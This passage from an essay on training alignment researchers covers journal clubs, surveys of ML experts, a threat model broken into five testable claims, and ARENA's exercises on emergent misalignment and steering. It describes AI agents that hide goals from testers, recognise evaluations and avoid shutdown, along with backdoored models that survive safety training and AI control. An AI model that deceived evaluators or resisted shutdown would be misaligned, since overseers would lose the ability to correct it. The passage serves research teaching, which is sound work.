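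A newcomer in such a group can learn which claims experienced colleagues doubt, and how often they disagree with each other. Google DeepMind's alignment team published a rare record of such disagreement in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who considers catastrophe from AGI very likely, had listed more than 40 arguments for that view, and eight members of the team rated them and added anonymous comments. One argument was that an advanced AI would think in utterly alien concepts. One member agreed, at least for highly intelligent systems, while another expected AI systems and people to arrive at many of the same concepts. Members also disagreed about whether anyone can verify what goes on inside a model, because some had more hope for interpretability than others. The team's joint papers show little of this disagreement.

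The team also found that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and the exercise's single score mixed up the two. A reading group could easily avoid this by asking separately whether a paper's result is right and what anyone should do differently if it is. The second question is closer to research taste.

A talk on work in progress lets a newcomer see results before anyone has decided what they mean. The speaker may be wondering whether an odd graph shows a discovery or a bug, and a colleague may argue for dropping the project. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes similar material in *Circuits Updates* (2025), and asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague who shares preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Some are early work that may grow into papers, and others are minor points that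 the team will probably never write up. But the team still chose these results and tidied them for readers, so the updates show less than a lab meeting would.

Visiting speakers may hold assumptions that the team doesn't share, and a newcomer can ask them why they chose their problem and what they tried first. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a weekly seminar in Berkeley. *FAR Seminar* (2024) lists talks by Marius Hobbhahn on whether developers can simply train models not to scheme and by Aaron Scher on a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, among others. An engineer who joined a team to work on scheming might never otherwise hear a serious case for such a treaty. The page lists only 21 talks between February 2024 and October 2025, so it must leave out most of a weekly series.

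Written criticism of a plan shows newcomers the objections that stop an experiment. These objections rarely appear in papers because the experiment is never run. If the colleague who proposed the Alice experiment circulates the plan and asks everyone to reply before seeing the other replies, newcomers have to look for the flaw themselves. They can then compare their objections with those of senior colleagues. Anthropic has a related formal practice. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team of that name, cites a requirement for internal review in the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

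### An eight-week group at MIT

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs an introductory reading group. According to its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), participants in the summer version meet weekly for eight weeks in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants, with no assigned work between meetings. After a self-paced introduction to machine learning, the group covers trends in AI, outer and inner alignment, threat models, oversight, interpretability and testing, governance, and finally research and careers.

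The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus* (2024) sets no homework and divides each two-hour meeting into about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. This prevents people from coming to the discussion without having done the reading, a recurrent problem in BlueDot's early courses. A team could use the same format for new hires, who tend to lose their reading time once they have a project. But an hour is only a third to a half of the time BlueDot's students spend preparing, and it leaves little room for long papers or written exercises.

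MAIA's week on threat models covers instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals), power-seeking, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment. Participants can hardly work through any of these step by step in one meeting. They will probably be able to name the threats afterwards, but would need more time to work out which step of a threat an experiment should test.

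However, a reading group is easy to update. In the spring, MAIA described its interpretability week as covering capability and propensity tests and alignment auditing. By summer, the description included evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is being tested) and the detection of deceptive AI. A laboratory could revise its list just as quickly when a new result undermines an old paper. MAIA gives no results for either version, so its example is not evidence that the format works.

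### What organisations disclose about their meetings

A job advertisement for Anthropic's alignment team mentions "frequent research discussions" meant to keep the company on its highest-impact work, but doesn't describe who attends, how they argue or whether new hires speak. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, describes its weekly research meetings for graduate students in one sentence of its *Spotlights*. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a research group, published a full guide, *Principles for Productive Group Meetings* (jsteinhardt, 2023), which began as an internal document. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) mentions lightning talks and lunch sessions for the roughly 40 people in FAR.AI's shared office. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have published no comparable account.

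METR has published the fullest account of a single session, though the session was a game and not a regular seminar. Kwa (2026) had a manager and two researchers play themselves for two hours. They kept their real priorities but pretended to have AI agents that succeeded half the time on well-defined tasks that would take a person 200 hours. The players wrote their own actions and those of their agents in a shared spreadsheet, held short meetings in between, and got through two simulated days. A newcomer would have seen experienced colleagues decide, hour by hour, which ideas were worth pursuing when agents could carry out nearly all of them.

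Two of the players scored the game nine out of ten and the third gave it eleven. These scores are evidence at the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, participants' reactions. One player, Tom Cunningham, thought junior people would struggle to contribute in such a world because they know the domain less well. He also expected feedback from colleagues to become a bottleneck. If so, teams will have more reason to teach judgment in groups, where several newcomers can hear a senior researcher's objection at once.

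### The 1988 trial

Linzer interviewed senior clinicians and historians for *The journal club and medical education* and found that the physician William Osler organised a journal club at McGill University in 1875, and that there may have been earlier ones in Germany and England. Hospitals later used the clubs to teach critical appraisal, which means judging whether a study's methods support its conclusions.

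Linzer and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits*, tested whether this works. They randomly assigned 44 medical interns to a journal club or to a series of control seminars, and tested everyone before and after. The club members had an average of five sessions. Because the researchers measured three outcomes separately, their results are unusually useful here:

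| Outcome | Journal club | Control seminars | Nearest equivalent in an alignment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading habits, by self-report | 86% improved | 0% improved | Keeps up with new papers |
| Knowledge of epidemiology and biostatistics | Larger rise | Smaller rise | Can define strategic deception |
| Critical appraisal of a test article | Slight rise | Slight rise, no significant difference | Sees what is wrong with the Alice experiment |

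The club made no clear difference to one outcome, critical appraisal, which is the closest to taste. Both groups improved slightly, perhaps because they took the test twice or learned from their hospital work. Without a control group, the organisers might have credited the club with the whole improvement.

The other two results have weaknesses too. After five sessions discussing papers, interns may have felt they should report better reading habits. Those who attended more sessions tended to gain more knowledge, but keener interns may have both attended more and studied more at home.

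The trial was also small. With about 22 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least roughly 0.85 standard deviations, which would be a remarkably large effect for five meetings. So the club may have improved appraisal by a moderate amount that the trial didn't detect.

### Later reviews

*A review of journal clubs in postgraduate medical education* (1998) covers three decades of studies. Residents who had learned critical appraisal knew more epidemiology and statistics, and said that they paid more attention to methods and were more sceptical of conclusions. But no study had shown that they read more, or read more critically. This casts doubt on the 1988 result on reading habits, which rests on the interns' own reports. *Planning and executing orthopedic journal clubs* likewise notes that people's ratings of their own skills improve more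 than their scores on objective tests.

A review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found only three suitable studies of teaching critical appraisal in any format, with a total of 272 participants (SUPPORT Summaries, 2016). One of them studied interns and is probably the same 1988 trial. In the latest edition of the review, *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings*, Horsley, Hyde and colleagues (2022) report significant gains in knowledge in two of the three studies. They conclude that such teaching "may result in modest gains", but they couldn't rule out bias.

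The most direct later evidence is *The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals* (Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd, 2020), which searched for randomised trials and found five, with 378 participants. On average, journal-club members scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on knowledge than people who had other kinds of teaching (95% confidence interval –0.09 to 0.39). That difference would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, but the interval runs from a slight loss to a rise to about the 65th. Ilic and colleagues also found no significant difference in attitudes or in whether people used research evidence at work.

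These trials compared journal clubs with other teaching, so they don't show that members learned nothing. They suggest that clubs teach knowledge about as well as the alternatives, but there is still no good evidence that they make people better judges of research.

### How far the analogy holds

Medical readers broadly agree on how to judge a clinical trial, an advantage that alignment researchers mostly lack in their own field. Published reading guides list questions to ask, such as whether the investigators assigned patients at random, whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment, and how many patients dropped out. A teacher can mark an intern's answers against these guides.

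Alignment has the beginnings of such standards. METR has contributed to two on evaluation methodology, STREAM and AEF-1. FAR.AI writes on its *News* page that its July 2026 workshop in Seoul showed researchers who want to make the field an engineering discipline and are discovering "how far its measurements still have to go". Researchers also disagree about questions that no reporting standard can settle, such as whether a model trained to mislead Alice is a fair stand-in for one that schemes.

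This makes the medical results somewhat discouraging. If five meetings didn't clearly improve interns' appraisal of papers when their teachers knew the right answers, five meetings on alignment papers probably won't do better. However, the interns mostly read about other people's studies, with long hospital shifts between meetings. No trial has tested a group like an alignment team, whose members may meet every week for years and can change an experiment the day after criticising it, then see what happens.

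Critical appraisal is also only one part of research taste. Because a journal club discusses papers that other people have finished, its members get no practice in choosing a question or deciding when to abandon a project. Talks on unfinished work and written criticism of plans give practice closer to those decisions, so a team with time for only one regular meeting should probably discuss its own plans more often than other people's papers.

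### Checklists, predictions and senior opinion

The medical literature gives modest support to structured appraisal. The 1998 review suggests that reading guidelines may help teach appraisal and may leave residents more satisfied. Nurses interviewed for *Professional experiences with journal club implementation in postgraduate nursing* wanted a fixed set of questions for each article, and lost interest when sessions turned into lectures. Ilic and colleagues propose testing whether it helps to add interactive work with auditing and feedback.

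An alignment team could write its own short checklist of questions. For an experiment on deception, the questions could be what else might explain the model's wrong answers, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and what result would have made the researchers drop their claim. The team could stop using the list after a few weeks so that newcomers also practise noticing problems unprompted.

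Predicting results has less evidence behind it, because none of these medical trials tested it. Its advantage is that newcomers who commit to a prediction can find out they were wrong. The organiser hands out a paper's question and method, everyone writes down the result they expect and why, and then they read the findings. For example, a group could read how Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert security flaws, and predict whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour. Unpublished experiments suit this better, since nobody can have heard the result. At METR, Cunningham wanted AI agents to include in every report their guesses about benchmark results and colleagues' comments. Newcomers would learn more by writing their own guesses before they saw the agent's.

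All these meetings also make it easy for newcomers to pick up senior colleagues' conclusions without the reasons, and those conclusions can change quickly. Rohin Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that, two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with that research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering such research out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safeguards. A newcomer who had learned only the old advice would now be giving bad advice, whereas knowing the reason for it would have let them weigh that reason against the new objection.

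Senior people in different teams also disagree. Wiblin says most people in AI safety think that AI systems will probably end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless developers make a massive effort. Shah, at DeepMind, finds this plausible but doesn't expect it by default. New hires who simply adopt their colleagues' views will therefore believe different things depending on which laboratory they join.

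Some borrowing of arguments is harmless, and most of the eight DeepMind researchers thought that people could make progress on alignment without coming up with all the arguments themselves. But a team that wants to know what its newcomers think should collect everyone's written views before the discussion starts and let the most junior people speak first. It could also keep the written ratings anonymous, as DeepMind's team did when it published them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the head of the team, but it also means newcomers can't ask the person who gave a puzzling rating to explain it, so each rating should come with a reason.

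## Teaching threat models to experienced machine-learning engineers

An engineer who has trained models for ten years has probably already formed an opinion of AI risk, whereas students in a reading group may borrow a senior colleague's because they don't yet have their own. Such engineers, who may join a safety team straight from product work, know how training runs go wrong and will quickly notice if the person explaining a threat model doesn't. But they are used to failures that show up in a log or a customer's complaint, and the threat model that most worries many alignment researchers involves a failure that makes the system appear to be working well.

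A safety team needs these engineers to develop threat models as well as follow the argument behind them. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* asks for "plausible and convincing threat models" of loss of control, and expects the new hire to help connect threat models to evaluations and safeguards. There is no public record of how any laboratory teaches this to engineers who arrive from other teams. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, interviews and university courses.

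### What machine-learning experts know and believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 33% for the alignment problem itself, and only 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

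People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI may read more about alignment, and the sample included safety researchers, who are likely to know the terms and to worry. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, including one that didn't mention AGI, and found no significant effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but only this part of the survey could have shown that learning about the risks changes minds.

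The respondents from industry most resemble the engineers a safety team would hire, though the published averages suggest there were only about 14 of them. They agreed more than academics or safety researchers that people overstate catastrophic risks, but they also disagreed more that safety work slows progress and wastes time. An engineer who thinks the risks are overstated may therefore still be willing to do safety work.

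Two papers give very different impressions of what AI researchers worry about. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers. Asked for their greatest worry, 3% named existential risk, 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. However, the survey ran in mid-2024, and that question can't show how many take a threat model seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Many of the 25 had worked on closely related subjects, so they don't represent the field. A teacher can't assume much from either result, and would do better to ask new colleagues what they think before the first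 lesson.

### One threat model as five engineering questions

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent that will have access to its customers' servers. The threat model says that the agent might behave well in testing while pursuing another goal, and then do serious harm. An engineer can treat this as five claims, each with its own measurement:

| What must be true | What a team could measure | What would count against it |
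|---|---|---|
| Training has left the agent with an unintended goal that holds across tasks | Whether its unwanted actions on many different tasks serve a common end | The failures vanish when someone rewords the task, or serve no common end |
| The agent can tell a test from real use | How accurately it sorts records of tests and of real use | It does no better than chance, even with training on the sorting task |
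| It hides the goal when it expects that revealing it would lead to retraining | Its behaviour on one task when experimenters change only what it believes about the consequences | Its belief changes but its behaviour doesn't |
| Safety training leaves the goal in place | Whether standard training removes hidden behaviour that researchers have planted | Training removes many kinds of planted behaviour, even when the trainers don't know what to look for |
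| After release, it can do serious harm before anyone stops it | How much damage people playing the misaligned agent can do with its real permissions | Monitors stop them every time |

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Models can already recognise some tests. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted security flaws in coding models, and the flaws survived safety training. Because those flaws were planted, it is much less certain that ordinary training would produce a lasting unintended goal.

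An engineer should also look for more ordinary explanations. The agent might behave better in tests only because test prompts resemble the examples in its safety training. To check, the team could write some prompts that look like tests but convince the agent that the work is real, and others that look like real work but reveal that they are tests. If the agent's behaviour depends on the style of the prompt and not on what the agent believes about the consequences, the team has found a gap in the training data but no evidence of deception.

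Breaking the threat model into claims also shows where people disagree. If an engineer gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. With 80% for each claim, the chain comes to about 33%. Two colleagues can therefore differ tenfold about the danger while differing only moderately about each claim. (There may also be other routes to the same harm, which neither figure covers.)

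Some engineers will object that the threat model can't be shown to be wrong, because a deceptive agent and an honest one would both pass the tests. This is a serious problem for any single test, but a team can measure how much evidence a pass provides by planting hidden goals in some models and checking whether its auditors find them. Suppose the auditors catch 80% of the planted goals and wrongly flag 5% of clean models. A team that initially saw a 10% chance that its agent had a hidden goal should lower that estimate to about 2% after a clean audit. If the auditors would catch only 30% of goals that arise naturally, the estimate should fall only to about 8%. How much a clean audit should reassure the team therefore depends on whether planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, which an engineer can research.

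### Vael Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, discussed arguments about AI risk with 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* reports that Gates paid the participants and spoke to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have made the sample less biased towards people who already cared about it. But few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

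Gates presented participants with two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals. Participants were split on both. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation.

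Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work. These are high percentages for a single conversation. But the questions allowed only yes or no, so participants who became more sceptical could also have answered yes. Gates also had no comparison group and relied on participants to judge what had caused their actions.

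It was hard to predict whom the interview would affect. None of the 12 people who reported taking new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, found that sympathy with the arguments didn't predict a lasting effect either. The best predictor was whether people said at the time that they had changed their mind about something (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Teachers may therefore learn more about a session's effect by asking what each engineer now thinks differently about than by counting how many agree with them.

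### Engineers' objections and the replies

The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and some of the objections are weaker now, though others are still good. Among the 22% who thought humanity would never build AGI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Few engineers are likely to argue this now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

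Several of Gates's interviewees expected testing to catch the problem before release. The threat model is about systems that recognise tests, so good test results can't fully rule it out. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. The case shows that a test can fail completely if the product can detect it, though it doesn't show that training would produce anything similar, because people wrote that software on purpose. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring cars on the road, which suggests that engineers who trust testing should also want good monitoring after release.

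Many also said that nobody would design an objective that gave a system an incentive to resist shutdown. The usual reply is that this incentive can arise without anyone intending it, as the camera-blocking robot in DeepMind's course illustrates. Developers also shape a language model's goals only indirectly, through data and rewards, which can lead to specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. This reply shows that good intentions aren't enough, but not that the resulting goal would be lasting or dangerous, and an engineer is right to ask for evidence of that.

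In Field's survey, 37% agreed with the related view that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that we can always turn them off. A company can stop a program on its own servers today, but somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, and a coding agent may do its damage in minutes. These objections are strongest for systems with few permissions and close monitoring, so they are also a reason to keep permissions limited and monitoring close.

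Engineers reasonably dislike warnings that leave out the mechanism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part in a survey about the future of AI. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. A teacher should accept this criticism and explain the mechanism, including the claims that have little evidence.

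Finally, 17 of Gates's interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI. Specialists in AI risk are also divided on priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns from a list of 24. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%, and dangerous capabilities got 22%. An engineer can find every claim in the table above plausible and still choose to work on cyberattacks. Explaining the claims again will not resolve this, because the disagreement is about priorities.

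### Three places to start a course

One option is to begin with the argument that AI could lead to catastrophe. *Reflections on Lens Academy* describes an introductory course built around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an audience's views changed over an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares gave a short talk, and Greg Kestin, a physicist who works on science education, raised counterarguments. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

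This was a general audience with very few experts, so the result is only weak evidence about engineers. People who knew little also gained the most confidence in their estimates, though nobody had asked them to explain how the catastrophe would happen. Starting this way shows newcomers early why the work might matter, but experienced engineers may find it too speculative. In a pilot with 28 machine-learning researchers, Gates and Collin Burns found that participants preferred technical texts by people in their own field and disliked philosophical ones. A commenter pointed out that the favourite, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, spent little time on AI risk, so its popularity doesn't show that it would teach a threat model well.

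Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts his ML Safety course from problems that engineers already know. An eight-week version begins with a review of deep learning, then covers two topics from safety engineering, accident models and rare extreme events. Students then study how models perform on unusual or adversarial inputs, how to detect anomalies, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one coding assignment, they can train a model to resist adversarial inputs. Existential risk gets its own lecture only in the last week, though some earlier readings discuss it.

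An engineer who has worked on cars that misread a stop sign in a blizzard can follow most of this without accepting anything about AGI. The unit on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, comes quite close to the coding agent's threat model. But engineers may conclude that ordinary quality control is enough, so a teacher needs to point out where the comparison ends. The threat model is about a system that responds to the people testing it, which snow on a sign doesn't do.

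The third option is to begin with experiments on current models, as Boaz Barak did in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course for students who already knew the basics of machine learning. Applicants had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Barak offered to repay up to $40 of their computing costs (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025). The course focused on measurement and scale. Its list of possible questions included how to define scheming precisely and how to find early indicators of a catastrophic risk.

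A group of students presented a small experiment on the topic at each lecture, and Barak reported in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025) that this was working well. The students finished with original research. One project in Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) studied how a model can pick up another model's hidden traits from data that seems unrelated to them. The course scored 4.43 out of 5 overall in Harvard's 2025 course evaluation, against a departmental average of 3.99. The score measures only satisfaction, and the students had competed to get in. Barak taught the course again in 2026.

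An experiment gives engineers something to inspect, change and try to break. But they can easily reproduce a result without knowing what it implies. Emergent misalignment shows that a little bad data can change a model's behaviour widely, which is relevant to whether training might produce unintended goals, but it doesn't show that the model would hide such a goal from its developers. Students who don't work out what a result implies could end up designing something like the Alice experiment.

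Nobody has compared the three approaches with similar groups of engineers. For people coming from product work, the best guess is that teachers should start with a small experiment, then set out the whole threat model and ask the engineers which claim the experiment tests. Gates's interviews give this some support. Some researchers said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems before they took an interest, and those who might work on alignment mostly wanted to learn more or have a specific question to work on. Lessons on reliability could come next for engineers who want to see how the problem relates to their old job.

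### Testing understanding without asking for agreement

Engineers understand a threat model if they can reconstruct it, say what each step assumes and work out which step a new result affects. They agree with it if they think it is likely enough to act on. Either is possible without the other. DeepMind's eight alignment researchers knew the arguments for catastrophe well and still disagreed about them. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, a large part of the reason for expecting those drives.

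Agreement matters to a team because people who think a danger is impossible may not spend an extra day looking for it. But if a teacher demands agreement, some people will only pretend to agree, and the team will lose their criticism. A quiz avoids this problem because students can answer it without giving an opinion. One Stanford course, for example, has weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings. Such quizzes may still test little more than memory.

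In a more demanding test, engineers would write one page explaining the threat model for the coding agent and another making the best case against it. Someone convinced by the threat model would mark the first page and a sceptic would mark the second, so each engineer would have to satisfy a marker who disagrees with them. Neither marker would know what the writer believes. Engineers could also anonymously give a probability for each claim, which would not be marked.

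The teacher could then hand out a new result and ask how it affects the case for the threat model. For example, a team might report that its agent behaved just as well when told in the prompt that nobody was watching. Engineers should first ask whether the agent believed the prompt. If it did, the result counts against the claim that the agent hides its goal to avoid retraining. An engineer could get full marks for this reasoning even if they think the whole threat model is only 1% likely. An engineer who thinks it is 50% likely should still fail for answering that the agent's good behaviour proves how well it is hiding, because then no result could count against the threat model.

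## ARENA's coding course

Many newcomers who can analyze a threat model can't yet write the code for an experiment that tests it. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches them how. It brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks of full-time programming, and pays for their travel, housing and food. Anyone else can do the same exercises online.

### From MLAB to ARENA

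ARENA grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran in January and August 2022. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. They wrote working versions of existing software from scratch, including the early language model GPT-2. Buck and Nadeau (2022) explain in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that people get feedback much faster from small exercises than from reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones.

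Some participants were surprised that MLAB taught so little about alignment. Buck Shlegeris, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, thought alignment research on real models takes basically the same skills as any other work with them. He reasoned that people could learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later, which assumes the skills will transfer.

ARENA has since added more alignment content. Its 2023 course spent much of its time on interpretability, and McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) wrote in *ARENA 2.0* that they wanted a better balance. They suspected that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like ARENA had produced so much teaching material on it. If they are right, a course can change what people choose to research by making one subject easier to start, without improving their judgment.

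### The five weeks

The optional first week covers neural networks. In the second, participants build a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and learn interpretability methods. The third week covers reinforcement learning, including the use of people's ratings to train language models. In the fourth, participants write their own test for a model, build an AI agent and study AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They spend the last week on a project.

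In early 2026 Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote a new chapter on alignment science. ARENA lists five sets of exercises for it, each taking a day or two. In one, learners build an "investigator agent", an AI system that questions another model at length to draw out bad behaviour. In another, they test which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer by having the model rewrite a step and checking whether the rest changes.

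### One exercise set, from instructions to result

The set on emergent misalignment covers how narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more widely, the finding that Boaz Barak's Harvard applicants had to reproduce. Learners work in a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with code they can run. An exercise typically describes a function's inputs and outputs. The learner writes the function, then runs a test to check it.

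Learners work with models that already show emergent misalignment. The exercises draw on research that includes *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Measuring such a rate by hand would mean reading hundreds of answers, so learners write an autorater, which has a second model score them.

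The learners then try steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. The model in that research has 48 layers, with 5,120 activations at each. The researchers averaged a layer's activations over misaligned answers, then subtracted the average over aligned answers. This gives a vector *v*, which points from aligned towards misaligned behaviour.

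Suppose that a layer had only two numbers, and that they averaged (3, 1) on misaligned answers and (1, 1) on aligned ones. Then *v* is (2, 0). If the activations *h* are (2.5, 4) at some moment, a researcher can do two things with *v*:

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards misalignment | *h* + *v* | (4.5, 4) |
| Remove the direction altogether | *h* − (*h*·*v* / *v*·*v*) *v* | (0, 4) |

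In a talk on this work, Soligo (2025) reported that adding the vector made a normal model misaligned and that removing it made misaligned models behave well again. The same vector worked on models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data, such as insecure code and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Learners who get this far in the course use a few lines of arithmetic to change a model's apparent character.

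In one exercise, learners work out why a steering experiment fails. Steering can go wrong in many ways. For example, if the added vector is too large, the model may write nonsense, which a poorly designed autorater could count as misaligned.

### Decisions that the exercise's author has already made

These exercises give people practice in writing and debugging experiment code, working with models and measuring what they do. But the exercises' author has already made most of the decisions that require research taste.

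The biggest decision was to study emergent misalignment at all. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict the effect, so somebody had to notice a result few people expected and decide that it deserved more work. ARENA's learners do neither, because the title of the notebook gives them the topic.

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how an author removes the smaller decisions too. The author first reproduces the research, often over one intense weekend, then splits the code into functions that each need only one new idea. Anything that slowed the author down is likely to become a hint. While preparing one set of exercises, the author found that the main technique had many variants, some of them complicated, and chose the simplest for the first exercise. This is good teaching, because a learner who had to work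 all of this out alone might give up, but it also means the author gets the practice in choosing what to try next instead of the learner.

The exercises can't settle every question of measurement either. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports that three models scoring the same answers produced different rates of misalignment. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged only two of 400 answers. A learner's autorater could pass every test of its code and still be much too strict about what counts as misaligned.

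The set on the science of misalignment comes closest to the Alice experiment. Learners take a case where a model avoided being shut down before it had finished its tasks, and change details of the situation to see whether the model was misaligned or just confused. That is the right question to ask about Alice, but here, as in DeepMind's exercises, learners know in advance what kind of problem to look for.

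They make more of these decisions in the last week, when they reproduce a paper or propose a small project of their own. For their 2025 project, *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in smaller models, then tried to undo it with further fine-tuning on text that presents AI as good. A reader objected that the project lacked an important comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated text, which might have had the same effect simply by making the model forget its earlier training.

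A project from the January 2026 course shows why the objection matters. reinthal, in *ARENA 7.0 Capstone*, started with a model that gave misaligned answers 31% of the time and fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The rate fell to 12.5%, though the problems have nothing to do with whether AI is good. This doesn't prove that the earlier result was wrong, but a reader can't interpret that result without such a comparison. One of its four authors was David Quarel, ARENA's head teaching assistant, so it is easy to miss a control in a one-week project even with expert help. (Projects that last months, with a mentor, leave more time to catch such mistakes.)

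### Pair programming and the daily form

For most of the course, participants work on exercises in pairs. In pair programming, one person usually types while the other follows, asks questions and looks for mistakes, and they swap roles regularly. Because each has to explain what they are doing, they may catch a misunderstanding before they lose an afternoon to it. If both are stuck, they can ask a teaching assistant for help on Slack.

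At the end of each day, participants fill in a form, which takes about two minutes, about how the pairing went and other topics. ARENA feeds the answers into an algorithm meant to match people with those they work with best. The 2026 reports don't cover how the algorithm weighs the answers or whether people learn more in the pairs it chooses. The partner someone most enjoys working with may not be the one who most often catches their mistakes.

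ARENA reported that participants in its May 2026 course disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else. Many thought it was the most valuable format and said it also taught them skills outside the curriculum. An employer could pair a new hire with an experienced colleague, who would have many chances to explain why they distrust a result, but this would take up much of the colleague's day.

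### The two 2026 cohorts

ARENA ran its seventh course (7.0) in January and February 2026 and its eighth (8.0) in May and June. About 370 people applied for 7.0, which had 29 participants. ARENA received 571 applications for 8.0, which 27 people started and 26 finished.

Participants rated their own ability from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert) before and after the course. They also estimated how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same level alone:

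| Subject | 7.0 self-rating | 8.0 self-rating | 7.0 weeks alone | 8.0 weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 9.4 | 9.6 |

(ARENA's summary of the 8.0 course puts the final rating for interpretability at 6.4.)

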